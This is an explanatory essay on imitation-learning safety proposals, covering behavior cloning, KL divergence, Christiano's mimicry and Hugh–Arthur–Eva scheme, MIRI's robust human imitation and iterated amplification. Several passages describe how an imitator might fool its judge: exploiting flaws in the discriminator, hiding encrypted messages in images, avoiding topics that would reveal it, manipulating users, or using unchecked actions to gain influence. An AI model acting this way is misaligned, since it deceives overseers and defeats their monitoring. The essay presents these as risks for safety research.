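# Safety proposals based on imitating humans, and what they foresaw about language models as simulators

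## Copying a human and maximizing a score: the background

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from examples of someone else acting. Engineers have used it for decades to steer vehicles and robots. Before large language models, several AI safety researchers also proposed it as a way to build powerful AI that would be less dangerous than the kind they expected. In Paul Christiano's version, called mimicry, the AI does what it predicts its user would do. Language models came later and learn in a related way, by predicting text that people wrote, so it is now possible to compare the older proposals with systems that exist.

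A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on the history, which is everything that has happened so far. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) treats both the demonstrator and the imitator as policies. The demonstrator is the person or system being copied, and the imitator is a system trained to act as the demonstrator would in the same situation.

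In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator is a sales representative who emails clients. An imitator reads the correspondence so far, estimates how likely the representative would be to send each possible reply, and draws one reply according to those probabilities. A maximizer instead predicts the score that would follow from each possible reply, such as the revenue from the account, and sends the reply with the highest predicted score. It does so even if that reply contains a lie about the product, whereas a good imitator lies about as often as the representative does.

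Safety researchers feared the maximizer for two reasons, both of which grow stronger as the system gets better at predicting. First, any score that people can write down is a stand-in for what they want, and a wider search turns up more actions that score well but aren't what they want. Second, almost any score is easier to raise with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so maximizers with quite different goals would all have reason to seek these things. An imitator is also trained on a score, but that score measures how well it matches the demonstrator's action, regardless of the action's consequences. Whether the imitator seeks money or power should then depend on whether its demonstrator would.

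Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which shaped much of this discussion, sorted advanced AI into four types, summarized in Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may be long-range. A tool is not designed to pursue goals. The list does not include a copy of a person. Bostrom thought each type could more or less emulate the others, so the choice among them is about control and has little to do with what the system could ultimately do. In an older reply quoted in the notes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even an oracle needs goals, because it has to decide what to find out and how to think before it can answer well.

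### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to build an imitator is behavior cloning. One records what the demonstrator did in each situation and trains a model to predict the action from the situation, as one would train a model to label photographs. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits the phrase to Donald Michie and describes the aim as reconstructing a skill from an operator's recorded traces. The early work covered pole balancing, piloting a Cessna and an F-16, and operating cranes, all skills that people who have them cannot fully explain.

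In Bratko's experiment, eight students learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, seeing only four bars on a screen and not knowing what they were controlling. Two who had managed it then tried to write their skill down as a computer program. After about a week, their program came close but still let the pole fall. One of the two later gave a learning program ten simulated seconds from each of two recordings of his own control, and got several controllers that worked.

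The working clone did the task but did not behave much like the student. It reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he did. Bratko suspected that part of the trouble was that operators switch from one goal to another as they work, and the recordings did not show which goal they were pursuing. Across the field in the 1990s, clones sometimes outperformed the people they were copied from, which researchers called the clean-up effect, but they often failed when the task changed a little.

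### Log loss and the two directions of KL divergence

A policy gives probabilities, so training needs a penalty that applies to them. The usual one is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's actual action. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.105 if the model gave that action a probability of 90%, 2.3 if it gave 10%, and infinite if it gave zero.

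On average, log loss splits into two parts. One is the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. The other is the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write p(a) for the demonstrator's probability of action a, and q(a) for the imitator's. The two directions are

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)]

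KL(p‖q) averages over what the demonstrator does, and KL(q‖p) averages over what the imitator does, where p and q are their respective action distributions. In a case with only two actions, one ordinary and one disastrous, the demonstrator might take the disastrous action once in a million times and the imitator once in ten. Then KL(p‖q) is about 0.105 and KL(q‖p) is about 1.06, about ten times as much. If the demonstrator never takes the disastrous action, KL(p‖q) barely changes, but KL(q‖p) becomes infinite. If instead the demonstrator takes the action once in ten times and the imitator once in a million, the two original values are swapped.

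Minimizing log loss minimizes the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator. This penalizes an imitator heavily for leaving out something the demonstrator does, but only lightly for sometimes doing what the demonstrator would never do. With unlimited data and a model able to match the demonstrator exactly, this divergence and the reverse one, from imitator to demonstrator, both go to zero, so the difference between them doesn't matter. When the imitator falls short, safety depends more on the reverse divergence, because the danger comes from the imitator taking actions that the demonstrator would be unlikely to take. Cohen and colleagues bound this reverse divergence.

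### Why mistakes compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that the cases a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. An imitator breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. For example, a model trained to copy a careful driver learns from recordings in which the car is always near the middle of the lane. If the model makes a small steering error, the car moves closer to the edge than the driver ever let it get. The model has no examples from there, so it is more likely to make another error.

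Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps and the clone errs with probability ε at each step in situations that the demonstrator brings about. The chance that the clone makes its first mistake at any given step is at most about ε, and it may then get everything wrong for at most T steps. Adding this up over all T steps gives a bound of T × ε × T, or T²ε, expected mistakes. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the bound is 25 mistakes. A clone that kept to its 1% error rate throughout would average Tε mistakes, or 0.5.

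Is the quadratic growth real or only a product of cautious accounting? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems in which it does occur. One is a sequence-prediction task by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is exactly

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

This calculation assumes a chain in which one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip happens to undo it. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the chain averages 9.4 mistakes over 50 steps. That is well under the worst case of 25, but nearly nineteen times the 0.5 for a clone whose errors stay separate. Over 500 steps, the chain averages about 225 mistakes, compared with 5 for the clone whose errors stay separate.

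Training on the situations the imitator itself reaches can bring the bound back to Tε. In the algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), Ross and colleagues first train a model on the demonstrator's runs. Then the model acts, the demonstrator records what they would have done in each situation it reached, and these records are added to the data for the next round of training. The resulting bound is uTε, where u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. For a car drifting out of its lane, u is small because a driver can quickly steer it back. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. DAgger also requires the demonstrator to remain available during training, so recorded data alone is not enough.

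### What changed between 2024 and 2026

For more than a decade these results counted as an argument against plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the argument is much weaker when the imitator is trained with log loss. The older analysis starts from an average error per step. Log loss summed over a run equals the log loss of the whole run treated as one outcome. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, minimizing this loss controls the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the run. The two have identical histories until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether it is measured on the imitator's situations or the demonstrator's. Compared with the demonstrator, the imitator loses nothing on a run without a departure and at most T on a run with one. Up to a constant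 factor, its expected loss is therefore at most T times a chance that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs. This removes the second factor of T without requiring a demonstrator on call.

The proof requires the model to use the same or nearly the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The model must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, an assumption known as realizability. When the demonstrator acts partly at random, as people do when they write, the number of recorded runs needed for a given accuracy can again grow with T² if gains and losses add up step by step. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even by questioning the demonstrator during training. If instead the whole run receives a single grade, the number needed does not depend on the length of the run, even when the demonstrator acts partly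 at random. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between imitator and demonstrator; small language models gave a similar but less clear result. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) starts from the same rates and studies when they still hold after continuous actions are rounded to a finite set.

Realizability is the condition most likely to fail, and more data does not fix the failure. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A human driver may react to a hand gesture that a car's sensors miss, and a robot cannot reproduce motions that its joints do not allow.

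When realizability fails, however, log loss can select a model whose distance from the demonstrator grows with sequence length, even when the same class contains a close match. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues proved this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). Every training objective that sums a penalty over steps has this weakness to some degree, and the way to avoid it in principle is impractical to compute. In experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), clones that lacked some of the expert's information also got worse over longer tasks. Comparing these experiments with Foster and colleagues' results suggests that this mismatch matters more than a shortage of data.

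Errors can compound faster in robotics, where actions are continuous quantities such as forces and an imitator never matches the demonstrator's action exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems where the effect of a small push would die out on its own, provided that both demonstrator and imitator are smooth and deterministic. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where the error doubles with each additional step, and proves that predicting actions from past situations reduces the growth. Text consists of discrete symbols, for which Simchowitz and colleagues note that the growth is at most polynomial. Realizability is much more of a problem for text,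 because a model of limited size has to represent the distribution of all the text on the internet.

### A language model runs the same loop

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In imitation learning terms, the history is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are all the people who wrote the training data. Training minimizes log loss on the next token, and Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this is a special case of behavior cloning.

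During training, the model only continues text from the data. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. From the second token onward, the model is continuing text that is partly its own output. If the third line of a worked solution contains a wrong sum, the model has to write the fourth line as a continuation of that error, just as the clone has to steer from wherever the car has drifted.

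So far the environment only appends tokens. It does more when the model's output operates something like a web browser, where the next page depends on what the model clicked. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes fine-tuning such agents on a teacher's recorded runs as behavior cloning with log loss, and applies the T²ε argument to them unchanged. Given the results on log loss, T²ε is better read there as a worst case than as a forecast.

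Two more terms entered the discussion in 2022. A simulator is a model that continues any situation by the rules it learned from its data. A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in a simulator's output. When a base model continues the correspondence between the sales representative and a client, it writes both sides, and both people are simulacra. People disagree about whether "behavior clone" is still an adequate name for such a model.

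## Christiano's copycat agent and its repair

Behavior cloning began with single skills such as balancing a pole. Christiano's mimicry extends the idea to everything a user does. In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, he calls such an AI a "copycat". He thought mimicry was more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed.

The copycat's appeal is an easily understood promise: it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would in the same situation. Nobody has to list possible catastrophes in advance or find a score that captures what people want.

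An obvious difficulty is that the user is never in the AI's situation. The AI may run a warehouse crane around the clock, for example, which no person could do by hand or without rest. Christiano proposes imagining that the user operates the AI by remote control, so that the user's actions have the same format as the AI's output. The user may still see things that the AI's sensors miss. Christiano leaves that to the predictor, which estimates the user's behavior from whatever readings the AI has. This only partly solves the problem. Suppose the user brakes for a child whom the car's camera can't see. The car can at best predict that the user brakes now and then, and if it acts on that prediction, it will brake about as often as the user did, but at the wrong moments.

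The user may also be bad at the task. For example, control software already moves a robot arm better than a person with a joystick can. Christiano suggests copying a person who already has AI help. One AI handles the basic motions, the person combines them to perform a complex task, and another AI learns from the result. Repeating this step leads to amplification, in which a person becomes more capable by consulting many copies of an AI assistant.

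One objection is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem that the person is already solving. Christiano replies that the predictor can use ordinary AI techniques as tools. If the user is about to choose a delivery route by comparing several, route-planning software will help predict the choice. This makes the copycat more capable but less simple, because the predictor now contains a planner. The safety argument then holds only if the planner does nothing except help predict what the user will choose.

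### The block-stacking objection

Christiano's main objection is based on the different strengths of people and machines. A machine can surpass people in many respects and still be unable to do some ordinary task the way they do it. He therefore expects most realistic systems to fail to copy a person exactly in any rich domain, so someone has to decide which inexact copy is best.

Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks nearly identical to the person's failures.

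Suppose the robot knocks the blocks over with probability q and stacks them slowly with probability 1 − q. Christiano claims that, for many natural definitions of "best", the best copy has q = 1 and knocks the blocks over every time. The table tests this claim on four measures. Higher numbers are better in the first row, and lower numbers are better in the others.

| Measure | q = 0 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
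|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching an independent human trial | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| KL(robot‖human), in nats | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 3.00 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, in nats | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The robot and the person do the same thing only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.05q. They match most often when the robot always fails, and even then in only one trial out of twenty.

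The person never stacks slowly, so any chance that the robot does makes KL(robot‖human) infinite. At q = 1, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If m is that average, then

JS = ½ KL(human‖m) + ½ KL(robot‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions that never overlap. Adversarial training, in which one network learns to tell copies from originals while another learns to fool it, reduces this divergence in the ideal case. The divergence falls steadily as q rises, so minimizing it also favors constant failure, but by a modest margin.

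Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For any q from 0.05 up, it equals

½ [0.95 + (q − 0.05) + (1 − q)] = 0.95

This distance determines how often the best judge can correctly guess, from a single trial, whether the robot or the person performed it. At 0.95, that judge is right 97.5% of the time. A robot that stacks slowly in 95% of trials is exactly as hard to detect this way as one that always fails. Christiano also said that constant failure makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person, but by this measure it only ties for hardest. According to *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), DAgger minimizes this distance.

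Language models are trained to minimize the opposite KL divergence, KL(human‖robot). Here it is infinite for every q, because the person often stacks quickly and the robot never does, so minimizing it doesn't favor any q. If the robot could instead manage a quick stack at most once in a thousand trials, the divergence would be lowest when it stacked quickly in that one trial and failed in the other 999. This preference is weak, since moving half of the probability from failing to slow stacking adds only 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035 nats, to a total of about 6.4.

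KL(robot‖human), the direction that Cohen and colleagues bound for safety, is the measure that most strongly favors failure, but it is clearly the right one to use in some cases. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* describes demonstrators who steer around an obstacle, some to the left and some to the right. A behavior clone may average the two and crash into the obstacle, whereas an imitator trained to minimize KL(robot‖human) settles on one side. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesizes that settling on a few of the demonstrator's habits helps in general, particularly when demonstrations are scarce.

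With the blocks, the same penalty rules out the only useful thing the robot can do, which is to stack them slowly. The copycat promises never to do anything its user wouldn't do, and the user never stacks slowly. A robot that keeps this promise and can't stack quickly may only knock the blocks over, so a better measure wouldn't both keep the promise and get the blocks stacked. Christiano concludes that an inexact imitator gives no such guarantee and that people shouldn't want one, because it would rule out the slow, successful stacking they want.

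Christiano was considering the copycat as a way to get useful work done safely, and a robot that only knocks blocks over fails at that. A defender of imitation could answer that the robot has learned everything it can copy, and that wanting the blocks stacked anyway is just wanting a safe AI that solves tasks by its own methods. This is fair as a description of imitation, but it doesn't make the robot useful for Christiano's purpose.

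One could instead change what the measure compares. If the record of each trial includes only whether the blocks ended up stacked, a robot that stacks them slowly but succeeds 95% of the time matches the person perfectly. jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, proposed scoring rules that emphasize some aspects of behavior over others. In a simple case, a person answers questions with a number, and the imitator learns a bell curve with the right mean and variance and samples its answers from it. The danger is that the imitator can give answers the person never would. If the person answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the bell curve has a mean of 50, and many of the imitator's answers fall near 50.

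jessicat thought it unclear how safe such rules would be, since an AI that does part of a task in its own way may do that part dangerously. A robot that only has to match the final pile of blocks pays no penalty for sweeping a cup off the table. Someone also has to decide which aspects matter, which brings back much of the work of writing down what people want.

### Meeting halfway

When exact copying fails, Christiano falls back on maximization. The AI can infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or a rater can score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior and the AI can seek a high score. He considers this sensible, but it brings back the risk that fooling the rater will be easier than doing well. A weak system is unlikely to fool anyone, and a very powerful one can imitate the person. Practical systems will probably be strong in some respects and weak in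 others, so they may be able to manipulate a user they can't yet imitate.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano proposes that the person do some of the adapting, by carrying out the task in a way that is easy for the AI to copy. The scheme has three parties:

- Hugh is the human overseer. He always completes the task, and within that limit he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
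- Arthur is the AI in training. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is, and it scores only by making its work look like Hugh's.
- Eva is another AI, which looks at their work and guesses who did what.

When Eva guesses right, it gains a point and Arthur loses one, and the reverse happens when it guesses wrong. This arrangement builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the real thing. Here Hugh takes the place of the real data, but unlike photographs, he can change how he works.

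Suppose first that Hugh keeps stacking blocks in three seconds. Eva sees one trial from each player and can be wrong only when both fail and it has to guess. Eva is therefore wrong with probability 0.025q, and Arthur's average payoff is 0.05q − 1. This is highest at q = 1, so comparing the two players side by side breaks the tie under total variation, and Arthur does best by always failing.

Suppose Hugh notices that his speed gives him away and slows down to ten seconds, which Arthur can match. If Hugh always succeeds, as the scheme assumes, Arthur does best by always stacking slowly. If Hugh still fails once in twenty trials, Arthur does best by failing equally often. In both cases the two distributions become identical, so every divergence in the table drops to zero and Eva can do no better than chance.

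*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts on Arbital, gives a similar case from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which Arthur, the AI, cannot learn to do, and Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars it can't get, and may end up with very few points even if it could have scored as well as the human in other ways. The remedy is for the human to stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to find another way to tell the two players apart. Eva also has to learn from all of Arthur's earlier strategies. If Eva trained only against the current one, the two could cycle through the same strategies, with Eva losing every time.

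Christiano says the scheme can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. This is narrower than it sounds. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, then both can move, but their intersection cannot. To make the idea precise, Christiano considers the ways of completing a task that Eva might sort into two groups, H for those it attributes to Hugh and A for those it attributes to Arthur. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn any such division for which both of these hold:

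- Hugh cannot learn to complete the task by a method in A.
- Arthur cannot learn to complete the task by a method in H.

With the blocks, Eva might attribute three-second stacking to Hugh and ten-second stacking to Arthur. Hugh can also stack in ten seconds, so this division fails and Arthur can learn the task. More generally, suppose Arthur never learns a task that Hugh always completes. Eva can recognize success, so she can tell them apart. If both have tried every adjustment they can, then neither has a way to succeed that Eva would attribute to the other. Therefore, no behavior available to both of them completes the task.

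The argument assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium, where each has learned all it can. It also requires Hugh to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. If Eva's rule is a weighted sum of a few features, he can read off the weights. For a more complicated Eva, he would need detailed feedback or an explanation of its judgments. Where Arthur can succeed only by methods a person cannot copy, Hugh needs AI help too. In the video game, he might order an AI-controlled character to move to a certain point and let it work out the steps.

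Christiano also observed that something like this happens without anyone planning it, as researchers choose tasks their systems can perform and methods they can imitate. Mental arithmetic illustrates the problem for language models. A person who multiplies two numbers in their head writes down only the answer. A model that can't get the answer in one step might get it with written working, but log loss on the person's text doesn't reward working that the text leaves out. A demonstrator who writes out every step is doing what Hugh does when he slows down.

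### Running the scheme without Hugh

Playing the game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so in deployment it happens only occasionally. Arthur receives data about the situation and the users' wishes and produces an action, x. The system usually carries out x, but sometimes it stops first, either at random or because another system has flagged a possible mistake.

Hugh then gets time to study the situation without seeing x. He can ask Eva, which hasn't seen x either, what it would treat as a sign of a human or an AI, and he can consult other AI assistants. He then produces his own action, x′, which should both be what he wants Arthur to do and look like Arthur's work. Eva sees both actions and guesses who produced which, and the payoffs are the same as before. Arthur chooses x to maximize its expected payoff assuming this check takes place, so making the checks rare doesn't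 change its objective, though it provides less training data.

Christiano's central safety claim is that no process in the scheme, except Hugh's own decision-making, explicitly or implicitly optimizes for consequences in the world. This makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. The claim fits ordinary adversarial training quite well, because the generator's parameters change in response to the discriminator's score, and nothing in that calculation treats the discriminator as something in the world that could be switched off.

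It fits a more capable Arthur less well. Arthur chooses the action that maximizes expected payoff, and the payoff comes from Eva's verdict. This is close to one of the options that Christiano had called a fallback to maximization, in which a rater scores how well an action reproduces the intended behavior. A system that can plan may be able to influence Eva's future verdict in ways other than acting like Hugh. The pause closes off some of these ways, because x has no effect outside the comparison until Eva gives her verdict. But Eva still has to examine x, and an x that exploits a flaw in Eva would score as well as a faithful copy.

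The rule that only the current round counts is also important, because if Arthur optimized for later rounds, it could use the many unchecked actions to gain influence over them. The payoff excludes later rounds, but that doesn't guarantee that a trained system will optimize only for the payoff.

The consequences of Arthur's plans also affect its incentives through Eva's judgment. Christiano points out that Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic plan, it can treat the plan as a sign that Arthur wrote it. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid catastrophes, which is reassuring, but that reason depends on the plan's consequences. The same goes for other effects that Eva can predict. If Hugh's business plans usually bring in a certain revenue, Arthur's should bring in about as much, because a far more profitable plan would reveal that Arthur wrote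 it.

I think this is a better defense of the scheme than the claim that nothing optimizes for outcomes. Unlike a revenue maximizer, which always gains from more revenue, Arthur gains nothing from doing better than Hugh plausibly would. The protection this gives depends on how many of the important differences Eva can detect.

### Robust human imitation

"Robust human imitation" was also one of eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), groups it with two other topics under act-based agents, which base their behavior on their users' short-term instrumental preferences. Taylor and colleagues arrive at imitation by considering how a system could recognize when its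 training data leave the right action unclear. A cautious system would stop and consult a person in such cases, and they ask what would happen if consulting a person became the system's whole objective.

The system would then aim to do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. Taylor and colleagues argue that if it pursued this aim correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had had the system's capabilities. It is hard to turn this aim into a score that rises as the imitation gets better. Christiano's blocks example shows how a natural score can go wrong, and Taylor and colleagues add the danger that a system might operate on the person's brain to find out what they would have done.

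They also doubted that imitation would extend to difficult work, such as designing a new type of jet engine or answering questions in topology. To copy an engineer, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. Similarly, Christiano considers the key problem with mimicry to be that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the goal by other means. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, also on Arbital, he writes that most other approaches to controlling AI have trouble keeping a system's behavior as intended while its abilities grow, whereas imitation has trouble getting the best performance out of the available abilities.

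To study the problem formally, Taylor and colleagues describe a system that is asked questions in ordinary language and must answer as a particular person would. It learns from a large collection of that person's earlier answers, and the aim is a statistical guarantee that its answers will eventually be reliably good. The setup closely resembles a chatbot trained on one person's writing, but language models learn from many people's writing, most of which wasn't written to answer a question.

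Adversarial training was one possible method, but its results depend on the judge. If the judge can assess grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. In 2016 slides for MIRI, Taylor left open whether the judge has to be smarter than the imitator and, if so, by how much. For some purposes, no advantage in intelligence is enough. In an example from the agenda, a system that produces pictures of cats hides encrypted messages in the finest details of the images, and a judge without the key can't tell these images from ordinary ones.

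*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, on Arbital, compares adversarial training with log scoring, which is log loss with the sign reversed. Log scoring removes the incentive to hide messages, because an imitator that favors pictures with a message in them has less probability left for the pictures that people actually make. But the score alone doesn't show whether the imitation is good. A judge can check a Sudoku and see at once that the imitator, unlike the person, failed to solve it, whereas a poor log score could mean either that the imitator is bad or that the person is hard to predict.

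Log scoring also requires the imitator to calculate the probability of a given answer, which can be much harder than producing similar answers. Suppose a person picks a secret word, scrambles it with a formula that is hard to reverse, and writes down only the result. An imitator can easily do the same with its own words, but finding the probability of a given result may mean working out which words could have produced it. Taylor and colleagues saw this as a strict limit on variational autoencoders, the log-scoring method they otherwise thought particularly promising. Base models get the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

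### Generators that hide the hands

The 2022 essay "Simulators" argued that GPT is a simulator and treated adversarially trained systems as a different kind of thing. One example was a GAN that always draws anime characters in poses that hide their hands. Hands are hard for such a network to draw, and a bad one would help the discriminator recognize the image as fake. The generator therefore does better by avoiding hands, as long as the pose still looks natural. Similarly, the robot with the blocks scores best by sticking to the one thing it can copy convincingly.

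Log loss prevents a model from avoiding hands in this way, because the real examples include hands and the loss is high when the model gives them almost no probability. In adversarial training, the discriminator judges the generator only by the images it produces. In theory, the best possible discriminator would detect that hands are missing and push the generator to match the real images. In practice, training often stops well short of that.

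Bau and colleagues measured such omissions in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019). They labeled the objects in real photographs of churches and in a GAN's imitations, then compared the area each type of object covered. People, cars and fences covered less of the generated images than of the real ones. The researchers also had the generator reproduce particular photographs as closely as it could. It left out the underrepresented objects, which the researchers had expected it to render poorly.

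If the same thing happened in a conversation, a text generator might avoid any topic likely to show that it isn't human. According to the 2022 argument, such a system is close to an agent that wants to pass as human, because adversarial training rewards it for the consequences of its own choices. An early remark that heads off a difficult question makes every later reply more likely to get past the discriminator. A base model gets no such reward during training, because it never generates the text it has to continue. The church photographs show that adversarial training can lead to omissions, but not that anything in the network wants to avoid detection. Evidence of that would be a system changing the subject more often when a judge is likely to catch it.

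Adversarial imitation is now used to train language models. Ye and colleagues, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), train a student model to imitate a larger teacher when only the teacher's written responses are available. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives a score, and it learns from pairs of responses to score the teacher's above the student's. The student then trains on its own responses to raise their scores. In Christiano's terms, the student is Arthur, the discriminator is Eva, and the teacher is a Hugh who never adapts.

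*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward in this method depends on which student responses the discriminator trained against. Its remedy is to keep training the discriminator on older student responses, much as Christiano wanted Eva to learn from all of Arthur's past strategies. The student cannot choose its prompts, so it has less room than the anime generator to avoid what it does badly, but it still controls what each response includes.

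## Imitating a human who has AI helpers

A perfect copy of a person can do only what that person can do. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's plan, presents this limit as a tradeoff for imitation's greater safety. Christiano proposes to get around it by using many copies, which run faster than the original even if they are no cleverer. A person who can delegate work to many copies should do better than they would alone, and the next AI can learn to imitate the whole group.

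Each round amplifies the person with copies of the current model, then distills the result by training a new, fast model to reproduce what the person and the copies produce together. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where H is the human and A[n] is the model after n rounds. H is an ordinary person in every round, and only the helpers improve.

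Cotra compares Christiano's loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go. The program's neural network suggests moves, and a slow search amplifies the network by using it to look ahead and pick better ones. Training then distills the search into the network, which learns to predict the search's picks directly, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The rules of Go determine who has won, but Christiano's loop has no such outside check. Its standard for a good answer comes only from how the person splits questions and combines the results.

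### One question through two rounds

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the loop on five tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. One is simple enough to follow by hand. In an everyday version of this task, an office has ten desks, and every week each employee moves to the desk shown on a chart.

| From desk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
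| To desk | 9 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a person is asked where the employee at desk 3 will be after 13 weeks, but has time to look up only three moves when working alone. The trainers first teach a model, A[0], to copy this person, so it can answer questions about three weeks or less.

In round one, the person must work out where the employee at desk 3 will be after six weeks. The person asks one copy of A[0] where someone at desk 3 will be after three weeks, and it answers desk 9. The person then asks a second copy the same question about desk 9, gets desk 10, and gives that as the final answer. The trainers collect many examples like this and use them to train A[1] to answer six-week questions directly. Each of A[1]'s answers replaces three human-sized steps, one by the person and one by each copy.

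In round two, the person splits the full 13 weeks into six, six and one. The person asks A[1] where six weeks from desk 3 leads and gets desk 10, then asks the same about desk 10 and gets desk 1. They then look up the last move, from desk 1, and answer "desk 9". A[2] learns to give such answers directly. Each answer represents seven steps, one by the person and three for each of the two calls to A[1].

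If the person makes two calls per question, an answer from A[n] represents 2^(n+1) − 1 steps. After ten rounds, that is 2,047 steps, although the person still takes only one step per question.

Mistakes can build up at the same rate. If every step had an independent 1% chance of spoiling the final answer, A[2] would be right 93% of the time and A[10] almost never. The person therefore has to catch errors along the way, or distillation has to become far more accurate than 99%. In the 2018 experiments, the procedure for finding the shortest route through a network included some of this checking. It queried the model for the first stop on the route, tested whether that stop was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

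### HCH

If the loop went on forever and every imitation were perfect, the model would end up identical to a person who can consult that same model. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines it through an operation Amp(M), in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification means repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M), and HCH is the point at which training changes nothing:

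M = Amp(M)

HCH is an enormous tree of people. The person at the top asks questions of people below, who can ask others, and so on. Training could reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time, so it is useful for reasoning about where training is heading. Since the tree contains only people, its safety depends on who they are and how they work together.

Training starts far from this ideal. Cotra's summary assumes that the first model is nearly as capable as a person. According to a comment on the post, Christiano said he would probably correct that assumption. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model at first answers at random, so the human gets no useful help and answers the easiest questions alone. The model learns those answers and can then help the human with slightly harder questions.

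### Copying the group or pleasing it

Amplification does not have to use imitation. In the approval-based version that Hubinger describes, the model learns to maximize the approval of a human who has AI help. In the office example, the person would use the helpers to judge the new model's answer instead of supplying one to copy, and the model would learn to give answers that score well.

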